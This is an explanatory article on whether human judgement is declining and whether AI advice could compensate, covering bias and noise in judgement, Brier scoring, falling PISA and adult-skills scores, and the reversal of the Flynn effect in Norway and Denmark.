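# Is human judgement getting worse, and could AI make up for it?

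## The claim and what would count as judgement getting worse

Judgement means making an estimate, evaluation or choice when the available facts do not settle the answer. A doctor uses judgement to decide whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy, and a bank officer uses it to decide whether to lend. Psychologists have catalogued errors in such decisions since the 1970s. In the 2020s some commentators and researchers have also claimed that people reason and decide less well than they did a decade or two ago. Some hope that AI advice could make up for the loss. AI advice here means a prediction, recommendation or answer that a machine gives to a person who still makes the decision.

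Such advice comes from two kinds of AI. Statistical prediction tools turn a fixed list of facts about a case into a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions on almost anything in ordinary prose.

### Two versions of the claim

In March 2025, John Burn-Murdoch, the chief data reporter of the Financial Times, argued in *Have humans passed peak brain power?* that the average person's ability to reason and solve new problems peaked in the early 2010s and has fallen since. The evidence was mostly test scores from 15-year-olds and adults, along with teenagers' own reports of trouble concentrating. Burn-Murdoch thought that "underlying human intellectual capacity is surely undimmed", since biology does not change in a decade. On this account, people use that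 capacity less well because they now spend more time on endless feeds and notifications and less time looking for things on purpose.

*The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a different complaint, that professionals who used to work through the data now passively accept what AI produces, and that their critical thinking and decision-making have declined as a result. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, published the essay on its blog as the author's opinion, not its own. The essay cites two works as evidence of the decline, one about flattering chatbots and one listed as a paper on "knowledge collapse", but neither tracks the quality of anyone's decisions from year to year. A professor of strategy at the business school INSEAD makes much the same complaint about company leaders in *AI Is Undermining Leaders' Judgment. Here's What to Do About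 It*.

Either claim could be true and the other false. Burn-Murdoch's decline begins around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots cannot have started it. The decline in the CFA Institute essay can hardly have begun before 2023. The two claims also suggest opposite remedies. If feeds and notifications have damaged people's concentration, AI might help by doing some of the concentrating for them. But if relying on AI is itself the problem, more advice from it would make people's judgement worse.

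Burn-Murdoch's distinction between mental capacity and its use is also an inference, because a test score reflects both. To separate them, a researcher would have to give people the same problem with and without encouragement to think hard. Psychologists have done roughly that with single puzzles.

### Judgement, intelligence, knowledge and skill

In one such puzzle Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is single. Is somebody married looking at somebody unmarried? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. More than 80 per cent of people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, who discusses the puzzle in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, adds that most people can work out the correct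 answer to such problems when "cannot be determined" is not an option. They therefore have the ability but do not use it when that answer is offered.

Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for the failure to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. Intelligence here means what IQ tests measure, the ability to hold information in mind and work on it. The tendency to resist the easy answer correlates with IQ at only about 0.20 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and skill with tools such as probability correlates with it at about 0.25 to 0.35. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in IQ account for about 9 per cent of the differences in the other trait. The correlations are higher when researchers combine several tests of each, but still well below 1. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* attributes part of the remaining differences to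 thinking dispositions, the habits that govern whether people use the ability they have. So a fall in intelligence scores would not by itself show whether judgement had changed.

Judgement also differs from knowledge. Suppose that 1 per cent of women at a screening have breast cancer, that the mammogram catches 90 per cent of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9 per cent of healthy women. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* works out what a positive result means. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so a woman with a positive result has roughly a 9 per cent chance of cancer. When David Eddy gave physicians similar figures, 95 per cent of them put the chance about ten times too high, according to *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*. They had every medical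 fact they needed but combined the facts wrongly. Judgement differs from skill, the practised ability to carry out a task, as well, since a surgeon may operate skilfully on a patient who did not need the operation.

Linus Pauling had all three and still judged badly. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Peace Prize in 1962, and then became convinced that large doses of vitamin C cure cancer. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes the case. In the 1970s Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron gave 100 patients with advanced cancer 10,000 milligrams of the vitamin a day, compared them with 1,000 other patients from the same hospital, and reported that the treated patients lived three to four times longer. But they had not matched the two groups for age or stage of disease. The Mayo Clinic then ran three double-blind trials and found no benefit.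 Pauling dismissed the trials and kept promoting the vitamin.

A case like this proves only that the thing can happen, as Lilienfeld and colleagues concede; nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to odd beliefs than other scientists. Their larger point is that critical thinking often fails to carry over from one field to another. That complicates any talk of a general decline, because people could get worse at judging medical claims while getting better at judging, say, investments. (Some economists give "judgement" a narrower sense, working out how much each possible outcome is worth.)

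### How judgement is scored

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat judgement as a kind of measurement, with the human mind as the instrument. The instrument can go wrong through bias, which is the average error of a set of judgements in one direction, or through noise, which is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of a group of people guessing how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. Nearly everyone guesses too short a time, which is bias, and no two guesses agree, which is noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) restates the scheme for cancer doctors.

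The two add up in a simple way. Take each judgement's error, square it, and average the squares. The result, the mean squared error, always splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Say that five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their average estimate is 110.

| Estimate | Error | Error squared | Distance from the average | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
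| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 30 | 900 | 20 | 400 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −20 | 400 |
| 120 | 20 | 400 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 100 |
| **Average** | **10** | **300** | **0** | **200** |

The bias is 10, so bias squared is 100. The variance, or average squared distance from the group's own mean, is 200. This is noise squared, so the noise is about 14. Adding bias squared and noise squared gives an average squared error of 300. Squaring also gives large errors a great deal of weight. The one estimate of 130 accounts for 900 of the 1,500 points of total squared error.

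The split matters because bias and noise have different remedies. If the five people pool their estimates and announce 110, the scatter disappears and the squared error drops from 300 to 100, but the bias is unchanged. On real panels, members' leanings can also be correlated, a problem that *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models mathematically. In the model, twelve evaluators with similar training, whose personal leanings correlate at 0.9, are steadier as a panel than one person but hardly less biased. The random part of their error shrinks to 0.29 of one person's, but their leanings cancel only about as well as those of 1.1 independent evaluators would.

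Researchers can also measure noise without knowing the right answer. They give several people the same case and measure how far apart their answers are, which Kahneman calls a noise audit. In a profile on the website of the bank UBS, he describes one with 208 American federal judges. The average sentence for the same case was seven years, and two random judges differed by four years on average. That much disagreement shows a problem whatever the correct sentence is. Researchers could therefore track scatter over decades, even in fields with no answer key. But less scatter would not by itself mean better judgement. If everybody consulted the same machine, their answers would converge, but they would also share any bias the machine had.

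Many judgements are expressed as probabilities, which need their own kind of score. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. In the standard example, given in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), about 70 of every 100 events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.7 should happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster can pass it by knowing only the long-run average. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for US Weather Bureau forecasts and described in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its common form, the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

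Suppose three people forecast the chance of rain on each of ten days. Five of the days look cloudy in the morning, and it rains on three of those five and on none of the others.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the five cloudy days | Forecast for the five clear days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Cal | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben can tell the two kinds of day apart. Cal can tell them apart exactly as well as Ben, but he loses nearly all the advantage this gives him because he is overconfident.

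Judgement has to be scored over many cases, because a single outcome is weak evidence of its quality. The economist Irving Fisher declared in October 1929 that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau and, as Dimand (2009) recounts, lost eleven million dollars in the crash. His judgement may have been terrible, but one failed forecast is not enough to show that. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance fail to happen about 30 times in 100, and anyone who looked only at those 30 would think the forecaster incompetent.

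### What would show a decline

Researchers could settle whether human judgement is getting worse by giving the same task to comparable people at different dates and scoring it the same way each time.

The task has to stay the same because scores depend on both the questions and the people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example. A forecaster who knows only how often events of a given kind happen, and always states that rate, gets an expected Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5 per cent of the time. People whose judgement had not changed would therefore score better on a later quiz with a larger share of rare events.

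One suitable test is the Adult Decision-Making Competence scale, described in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*. Its six parts cover, among other things, whether people give the same answer when only the wording changes, whether they are as accurate as they think they are, and whether they can abandon a plan on which they have already spent money. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, report that people who score higher suffer fewer of the mishaps that can follow from poor decisions, from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people with more money or schooling have both better scores and fewer mishaps.

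There is no long run of results on judgement. Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, finds it remarkable that decades of prize-winning research on bias had brought so little success in building a test of rational thinking. Burn-Murdoch also notes how little consistent, long-running research there is on attention and mental capacity. People who argue for a decline therefore use data that other organisations collected for other purposes, such as the reading and mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

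Finding comparable people is the harder condition to meet. An average can fall between two dates for four reasons, and only some of them mean that people now judge worse than people did in the past.

- **Ageing** is what happens to each person as the years pass. Somebody may be slower at 70 than at 40, in any century.
- **A cohort effect** is a difference between people born at different times, measured at the same age. If today's 30-year-olds do worse than the 30-year-olds of 1995 did, perhaps because they had a different schooling, that is a cohort effect.
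- **A period effect** reaches people of all ages at about the same time, as a pandemic might, or the spread of smartphones.
- **A composition effect** comes from a change in who takes the test, with no individual changing. Suppose that graduates average 70 points and everyone else 50. A sample with 80 per cent graduates averages 66. If the next sample has 50 per cent, the average drops to 60, and nobody has got worse.

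Researchers cannot separate the effects of ageing, cohort and period by arithmetic alone, because a person's age is always the date minus the year of birth. They have to add an outside assumption or at least hold one factor constant. Burn-Murdoch holds age constant by noting that adults' scores fell in every age group, which means that an older population cannot explain the whole decline. A period effect would produce that pattern. But the 40-year-olds in the later survey were born later than those in the earlier one, and some of them may have grown up in another country and another language. Cohort and composition effects therefore remain possible until somebody checks for them.

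### The argument in four premises

The case for AI as a remedy needs four things to be true:

1. Judgement has declined.
2. Machines judge better in the places where people fall short.
3. People decide better with a machine's advice than without it.
4. Over-reliance on that advice, and the skill people lose by using it, do not cancel the gain.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If judgement has held steady, there is no loss for AI to make up, but its advice could still be worth having. Kahneman's federal judges disagreed by years over the sentence in a single case, and that would be worth fixing even if judgement had not declined. A machine that outscores people also does not automatically help them, because a person who keeps the decision can reject good advice and accept bad advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong.

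The CFA Institute essay argues against premise 4 but also supports premise 1, because if the essay is right, AI would contribute to the decline in judgement and fail to make up for it. Much then depends on when and how judgement is measured. An analyst might make better decisions with a tool every day for a year, but by the end make worse decisions without it than before. Whether that analyst's judgement has improved depends on whether the measure covers the person alone or the person using the tool, and on how often the person will have to work without it.

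## Falling scores in tests of pupils and adults

Most of the evidence for a decline comes from two surveys run by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy and numeracy. Average PISA scores have fallen, and in most countries adult literacy has fallen or stayed about the same. Neither survey was designed to measure judgement, although a few questions come close to it.

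### What pupils have to do

About 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took the latest PISA test in 2025, and the OECD published the results in September 2026. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, OECD secretary-general Cormann (2026) compares the method to an opinion poll. Each country tests a sample of pupils, and together the samples represent around 33 million 15-year-olds. The pupils do not revise for the test, and the result does not affect their grades.

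The reading exercises imitate everyday tasks. In one, from ETS's *PISA 2018 Released Field Trial New Reading Items* (2019), somebody asks on an internet forum whether she can give aspirin to an injured hen. Pupils read the replies, pick the most reliable one and explain their choice. They can get credit for choosing the owner whose own hen recovered after aspirin, or the owner who always checks with her vet, but not for choosing the trader who is advertising a business. (The organisers tried this exercise out on pupils and then dropped it from the main test after objections to its content.)

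The mathematics questions range more widely. An easy one in OECD's *What can students do in mathematics, reading and science?* shows four rows of red and blue triangles, and pupils work out what percentage would be blue if the pattern ran to a fifth row. A very hard one, in OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)* (2023), has a spreadsheet showing the percentage of land under forest in a list of countries, and a claim that South Korea has more forest than any other country on the list. South Korea has the highest percentage, but the spreadsheet doesn't give each country's area, so the data do not support the claim. The question is at Level 6, the top of the scale, which only 2 per cent of pupils in OECD countries reached in mathematics in 2022.

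### How far the scores fell

The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that pupils in its member countries averaged about 500 points and roughly two thirds of them scored between 400 and 600. The changes below come from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* and its announcement of the results. "Advantaged" pupils are the quarter with the best-off families, and "disadvantaged" pupils the quarter with the worst-off.

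| Subject | All pupils, 2015 to 2025 | All pupils, 2022 to 2025 | Advantaged, 2022 to 2025 | Disadvantaged, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 | −20 | −4 |
| Mathematics | −22 | −9 | −14 | no clear change |
| Science | −7 | no clear change | −8 | no clear change |

A fall of 28 points on this scale puts the average reader of 2025 roughly level with a pupil ranked 39th from the bottom out of 100 in 2015. The OECD often converts points into years of schooling, at about 20 points a year. It gets that figure from countries that moved their test dates between rounds, which lets statisticians compare pupils of slightly different ages. The latest estimates, from ten countries and economies, average about 20 points but range from around 10 in Serbia to 25 in the United Kingdom. The OECD therefore warns against using one figure to convert every difference into years, although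 its own announcement does this when it equates the fall in reading with about a year and a half of learning.

Reading scores fell significantly between 2018 and 2025 in 56 of the 74 school systems with comparable data, according to *PISA 2025*, a guide to the results by the OECD's director for education (Schleicher, 2026). But Türkiye's reading score rose 16 points between 2022 and 2025, and the United Kingdom's held steady.

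The larger falls among advantaged pupils have narrowed the gap between rich and poor. In reading it shrank from 88 points in 2018 to 77 in 2025. But the gap between the highest and lowest scorers grew to the widest that PISA has recorded. Both changes are possible because family background predicts scores only weakly, accounting for 12 per cent of the variation in science scores within countries. Many advantaged pupils score badly, and more do so now than in 2018.

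The share of pupils who fall short of the basic level in all three subjects also depends on whom the OECD counts. The OECD puts it at 20 per cent, up from 16 per cent in 2022. Schleicher's guide gives a higher figure, 29 per cent, up from 25, because it includes 15-year-olds whom the test does not cover. Both figures rose by four points, but comparing the 16 per cent from one series with the 29 per cent from the other would wrongly suggest a rise of 13 points.

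### Ability or effort

Pupils who gain nothing from a test may not try hard. If fewer try now than in 2018, scores could fall without any loss of ability.

In most countries, pupils who took the OECD's reading test in 2025 reported making less effort than pupils did in 2018 or 2022, and their performance dropped most in the later parts of the test. The test opens with simple statements that pupils have to process quickly, and the share of "hasty readers", who answered these fast and wrongly, rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. The OECD's summary gives a different figure, with instances of hasty reading nearly doubling to 9 per cent over the same period. Pupils also got further through the test, so they may be guessing at difficult questions that earlier pupils never reached.

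Other evidence counts against fatigue and carelessness as the main cause. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compares pupils randomly assigned to take reading in the first hour of the test with those assigned to take it in the second. Pupils score more than 10 points lower on average in the second hour, but this gap has not grown. In most countries the decline since 2018 was, if anything, steeper among pupils who took reading first.

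The same analysis includes a check for careless answering. The questionnaire that comes with the test includes contradictory statements, such as one about being lonely at school and another about making friends easily there. A pupil who ticks "strongly agree" for all of them is probably not reading them. Across 23 OECD countries, slightly fewer pupils gave such uniform answers in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

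Haste is also too rare to account for much of the fall. If the share of hasty readers grew by five percentage points and each additional hasty reader lost 100 points, a fifth of a typical score, the average would drop by only 5 points. Reading scores in OECD countries fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025.

Schleicher nevertheless concludes that the falls in reading "primarily reflect a decline in focus and attention". A general loss of attention should have lowered science scores too, since the same pupils answer both sets of questions and their scores in the two subjects correlate at 0.87. Yet science scores have barely changed since 2022. The problem seems to be more with long texts, where success rates fell fastest. Between 2018 and 2022, pupils' results also fell most on questions that required evaluating what they read or combining several sources, and least on those that required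 finding a single fact. Over the longer period to 2025, the falls were more even across types of question, but text length still mattered.

A pupil who has read few long texts may be unable to follow one, unwilling to try, or both. Unwillingness can lead to inability, because a person who never makes the effort gets no practice. PISA cannot distinguish the two, because it offers no reward for trying and so does not measure what pupils could do if they cared about the result. Scores on intelligence tests may also reflect effort as well as ability.

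### Adults

For the second Survey of Adult Skills, in 2023, interviewers tested around 160,000 people in 31 countries, 27 of which had also taken part in the first round about a decade earlier. The OECD reports that literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark and fell or stagnated nearly everywhere else. Numeracy results were more mixed, with gains in eight countries. The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024) reports that literacy fell by 12 points in the United States and 23 in South Korea, on a scale that runs to 500. Singapore lost 3 points in literacy and gained 17 in numeracy.

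These averages don't show that, in most countries, the lowest-scoring tenth of adults did worse in literacy than the lowest-scoring tenth had done before, while the top tenth improved. That fits badly with the idea that everybody has become duller.

According to much-quoted figures from the survey in Burn-Murdoch's article, 25 per cent of adults in rich countries, and 35 per cent in the United States, cannot use mathematical reasoning to evaluate the validity of statements. These figures match, to within a point, the shares of adults who scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy. Adults at Level 1 can typically do sums with whole numbers or money and find a figure in a simple table, but struggle with problems that take several steps. Evaluating statements is the kind of task that becomes manageable higher up the scale. The figures therefore summarise a whole numeracy test, using a cut-off that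 the OECD chose, and the survey did not separately test whether people can spot a bad argument. They also measure the share of low scorers at one time, not a change over time. American numeracy did fall between the rounds, but the drop of 7 points is far less dramatic than the 35 per cent figure might imply.

Some of the change in scores between rounds may come from how the test was given. In the first round, interviewers brought a laptop and gave a paper booklet to anyone who could not use it. In the second, everybody used a tablet. The OECD repeated some of the old questions to put both rounds on the same scale, but a 60-year-old who rarely uses a tablet may still find it harder than paper.

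People have also become harder to recruit. In the United States, about 70 per cent of the sampled adults took part in 2012 and 28 per cent in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics, which ran the American survey. Statisticians correct for this by giving more weight to people from groups that responded less, such as the less educated. The correction fails if, within each group, those who agreed differ in skill from those who refused. The measured decline could then be too large or too small. It would be too small if poor readers are the most likely to refuse a reading test. PISA has a milder version of the problem. The OECD attaches a warning to the 2025 results of six countries, including the United States and Canada, because those countries missed at least one of its sampling standards.

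Migration can lower a country's average score by changing who lives there, even if nobody's skills decline. In nearly all the countries surveyed, adults born abroad score lower than those born there, and the OECD says that growth in their numbers explains part of the fall in literacy in some places. Many of them take the test in a second language. An engineer who moved to Sweden last year may read Swedish badly but still judge a bridge design as well as ever. Among pupils, the effect looks small. The OECD found that changes in who attends school do not explain the overall decline in PISA scores, and the gap between immigrant and other pupils has stayed about the same.

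### Ageing

An ageing population cannot affect PISA scores, since everyone who takes the test is 15, but it could lower the average score in the adult survey. Suppose older people score 90 on a test and everybody else scores 100. If older people make up 15 per cent of the population, the average is 98.5. If their share grows to 25 per cent, the average falls to 97.5, even though neither group's score has changed.

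The size of such an effect is easy to work out:

change in average = change in the group's share × gap between the groups

In this example, the change is 0.10 × 10, or 1 point. With a 30-point gap between old and young, the older group's share would have had to grow by 40 percentage points in a decade to produce the 12-point fall in American literacy. It grew by nowhere near that much, and the survey excludes everybody over 65. Burn-Murdoch's observation that scores fell in every age group also suggests that ageing does not explain the fall. The formula also applies to migration, where both the gap and the change in share can be larger.

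It is harder to measure how much skill people lose as they age, because in a single survey the old differ from the young in schooling as well as age. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) instead followed some 3,300 German adults, who took the test from the Survey of Adult Skills twice, three and a half years apart. On average, people's skills rose up to their forties, after which literacy slipped slightly and numeracy fell more. But older people lost skill only if they read and calculated less than average at work and in daily life. White-collar and highly educated workers who used these skills more than average kept improving past their forties.

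Skills may decline because people don't use them, as the paper's subtitle, "use it or lose it", implies, but people who find reading harder may also do less of it. Because all the participants grew older over the same few years, the study cannot fully separate the effects of ageing from those of other changes in Germany at the time.

Financial decisions have a different age profile. In *The Age of Reason*, Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and colleagues (2009) looked at the interest and fees that Americans paid on mortgages, car loans, credit cards and other credit. Middle-aged borrowers paid the least, and costs were lowest at around age 53. One test was a credit-card offer with a low rate on debt transferred from another card and a high rate on new purchases. The bank put repayments towards the transferred debt first, so the best plan was to transfer the debt and then buy nothing with the new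 card. Middle-aged customers were the most likely to work this out.

The paper's explanation is that experience accumulates with age while the ability to analyse a new problem declines, and the two balance best in the early fifties. The data compare people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between generations. Still, these were real choices with a cheaper option available, so they are better evidence of judgement than a reading test. They also complicate the claim that ageing societies make worse decisions. If this pattern holds, borrowers in a country would make fewer mistakes as their typical age rose from 30 to 50, and ageing would start to do harm only later.

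### Why scores fell

Thomas (2026) reported for Reuters in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* that average PISA reading scores fell from a high of 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025. Chatbots arrived a decade after the peak, so they did not start the decline, but they could have added to it since. In 2025, pupils who used AI to draft their written work scored around 20 points lower in science than those who did not. This may be because weaker pupils use AI more, and only experiments can show whether using it lowers scores.

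The pandemic also came too late to have started the fall in reading. Its timing fits the fall in mathematics better, because scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The OECD argues that school closures have no simple relationship with later results. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by about 21 points in Sweden, which had kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, but did not change significantly in Costa Rica, which had closed its schools for around 20 weeks. This comparison would miss any immediate damage from closures, because that would already have lowered the 2022 scores. The closures could also have had slower effects, for example through attendance. In OECD countries, the share of pupils in their fourth year of school who were absent at least once a fortnight rose from 10.7 per cent in 2019 to 14.8 per cent in 2023.

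The timing of the fall in scores fits two possible causes, screens and the decline of reading for pleasure. Between 2009 and 2018 a growing share of pupils reported that they read only if they had to, and pupils read fewer novels, magazines and newspapers. Since 2022 the share who spend more than an hour a day browsing social networks has risen by almost six percentage points. The pupils tested in 2025 were born around 2009 and grew up with smartphones.

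But phones spread almost everywhere, and reading scores did not fall everywhere. Türkiye's trend over the decade is upward by 34 points. Nor do haste and falling scores go neatly together. Hasty reading rose by more than ten percentage points in Bulgaria, Kosovo and the Dominican Republic, where pupils also report more digital distraction than average. Bulgaria's reading trend is down 44 points over the decade, but Kosovo's is down only 9 and the Dominican Republic's 7, against 27 for the OECD. (Kosovo and the Dominican Republic started from very low scores and had less room to fall.)

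Reading scores have tended to fall further in countries where fewer pupils now call themselves curious about many different things, with a correlation of 0.54. That leaves about 70 per cent of the differences between countries unexplained, and poor readers may lose their curiosity because they find reading hard.

A cause that acts only on teenagers is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The OECD compared PISA with PIRLS, a reading test for children of about 9 or 10. Many of the children who took PIRLS in 2016 were old enough for PISA in 2022, and most of the falls in PISA had already appeared in the earlier test. So part of the problem starts in primary school or at home. Disorder in classrooms also cannot explain lower scores among adults who left school decades ago, but a general decline in reading long texts could. Less reading seems the most plausible single cause of the fall in literacy,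 but the evidence is only that the two trends match, and the fall in mathematics scores needs some further explanation.

### How close the tests come to judgement

The forest question shows the overlap most clearly. A pupil has to notice that the facts do not settle the matter and resist an answer that looks right, which is much of what good judgement involves. The puzzle about Jack, Anne and George invites the opposite mistake, which is to decide too soon that the answer cannot be known. The question about the injured hen requires pupils to judge how reliable a source is, as people must when they look up medical advice online.

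PISA's science test probably comes closest to measuring judgement. One of the three abilities it covers is finding scientific information, judging its credibility and using it to make decisions. Science scores fell by 7 points in ten years, a quarter of the fall in reading. If pupils had become generally worse at weighing evidence, science scores should have fallen more.

Both surveys leave out much of what judgement involves. Their questions have answers that a marker can look up, whereas judgement is needed when the facts don't settle the answer. Pupils do not have to say how sure they are, so their scores don't measure calibration. Neither survey repeats a problem in different words to see whether the answer changes. Nor does anyone have to choose between two things they want, or abandon a plan they have already spent money on.

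PISA includes some questions about pupils' habits of mind. In 2025, 83 per cent of pupils in OECD countries agreed that they should check information from one source against others before accepting it. Only 46 per cent agreed with this and also trusted scientific evidence over common sense. These answers are opinions about how one ought to think, and pupils who agree that sources need checking may not check them.

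A 28-point fall in reading scores would go with a fall of roughly 7 to 10 points on a judgement test with the same scale, under two assumptions. The first is that reading scores are correlated with judgement about as weakly as IQ is with skill at probability (0.25 to 0.35). The second is that a correlation across individuals also holds for changes over time. The second assumption is doubtful. Average height and average reading scores can both rise for a century without either affecting the other, and judgement could just as easily hold steady while reading declines.

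## Intelligence tests and whether lower scores mean lower ability

Intelligence tests have a much longer record than the OECD's surveys. Norway and Denmark have tested most of their young men for military service since the 1950s, with nearly the same questions throughout. In both countries the scores rose for decades and then fell by a smaller amount. Psychologists disagree about whether ability rose and fell with the scores.

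### The rise and the fall

Psychologists set the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, the political scientist James Flynn reported in 1984 that American scores had risen by 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers then found similar gains in most of the world, and the rise became known as the Flynn effect. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) puts the average gain at about three points a decade. Scores rose by three to four points a decade on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as completing a pattern of shapes, and by about two on tests of crystallised intelligence, which is learned knowledge such as vocabulary.

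Danish test results show that gains in scores shrank before they reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) used the results of 1.56 million men to estimate the change for each decade of birth.

| Danish men born in | Change in average IQ over the decade |
|---|---|
| 1940s | +3.8 |
| 1950s | +2.5 |
| 1960s | +1.3 |
| 1970s | +0.3 |
| 1980s | −0.6 |
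| 1990s | −1.3 |

These figures come from a smooth curve, and complete scores exist only for men born before 1959 or after 1986, so the peak around 1980 is an estimate. The last figure also doesn't show a sudden one-point drop between men born in 1991 and 1992, which coincided with the army's switch from paper to computer tests. Scores then levelled off. But a growing share of men, around 20 per cent by the end, were medically exempt and never took the test. They tended to be worse off in ways that go with lower scores, so the average for all men may still have fallen.

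In Norway, the average test score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Researchers have also reported declines in Finland and the Netherlands. In the United States, one review found the usual gain of three points a decade up to 2014, but a later study found declines.

Norwegian scores peaked around 1993, when the men born in 1975 reached conscription age. The peak in reasoning that Burn-Murdoch describes came about twenty years later. Whatever lowered the Norwegian scores started before smartphones and social media.

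### Comparing brothers

Some researchers blamed the fall on a composition effect, arguing that less able parents were having more children. Suppose that sons score 110 in ten families and 90 in ten others. If each family has one son, the average is 100. If the lower-scoring families have two sons each, the average drops to about 97, but younger brothers still score as well as their elder brothers.

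In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested whether a change in the mix of families had caused the fall in scores. They linked the scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 to family registers and compared full brothers. If the mix of families had caused the fall, brothers born several years apart should have differed only by the small amount that birth order usually predicts. Instead, the rise, turning point and fall all appeared within families. According to *Reason*, scores within families rose by 0.20 points a year up to the 1975 births and then fell by 0.33 points a year, almost the same as the figures across families, 0.18 and 0.34.

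The close match depends on some statistical corrections. In a plainer account, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg explain that with a simpler method they found a much smaller fall within families than across them. The two falls matched once the researchers looked only at families whose first two children were boys and adjusted for three things. First, a boy with a very high score usually has a brother closer to the average. Second, the disadvantage of being born later can change over time. Third, more men had no score towards the end of the period, and those men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages understated the fall.

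Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found that less able men had fewer children. Immigration cannot have directly changed the mix of men in the analysis, which covered only those born in Norway to Norwegian-born parents. The cause must be something that changes over time and affects brothers differently, such as schooling, media or health, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg did not identify which.

Comparing brothers does not show whether the younger ones were less able or just worse at this test. For example, a younger brother is less likely to know a word that has gone out of use, however able he is.

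### How a question gets harder with age

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group or year compared. Two people of equal ability then have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever year they take the test.

Suppose a vocabulary test from the 1950s asks what "wireless" means, and the right answer is "radio". People take the test in 1960 and in 2000, and analysts sort them into three bands by their marks on the other questions, using the same cut-offs both times. In this invented example, a third of people fall into each band in both years.

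| Marks on the other questions | Right about "wireless" in 1960 | Right about "wireless" in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 40% |
| High | 100% | 60% |
| **Everyone** | **80%** | **40%** |

People in the same band are equally able, yet those tested in 2000 do far worse on this question. If five words in a 20-word test have aged like this, the average score falls by two words even though ability hasn't changed.

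A real loss of ability would produce a different table, with more people in the low band but each band doing as well on "wireless" as it did in 1960. For example, if half of people were in the low band, 30 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent in the high band, 74 per cent overall would get the question right, a lower figure than in 1960.

Something close to the invented case happened in France. A study by Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn, quoted in Thompson (2015), reported that French IQ had fallen by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2008–9. The figure came from 79 people who took both an old and a new version of the same test. *No negative Flynn effect in France* (Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon, 2021) reanalysed the data and found a significant decline only in the parts that mainly test cultural knowledge. In those parts, about a quarter of the questions had become harder for people of equal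 ability. The more a part depended on French culture, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of 0.95.

Checking one question against the others works only if most of the others have not become outdated. If schools taught less calculation by hand and every question in an arithmetic test became harder by the same amount, no single question would stand out. To detect this, analysts compare arithmetic scores with scores on other kinds of test. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, and statisticians use this overlap to estimate a general ability. If general ability falls, scores should fall on every kind of test, and most on the tests most closely related to it. If only arithmetic scores fall, the cause is more likely to be specific to arithmetic.

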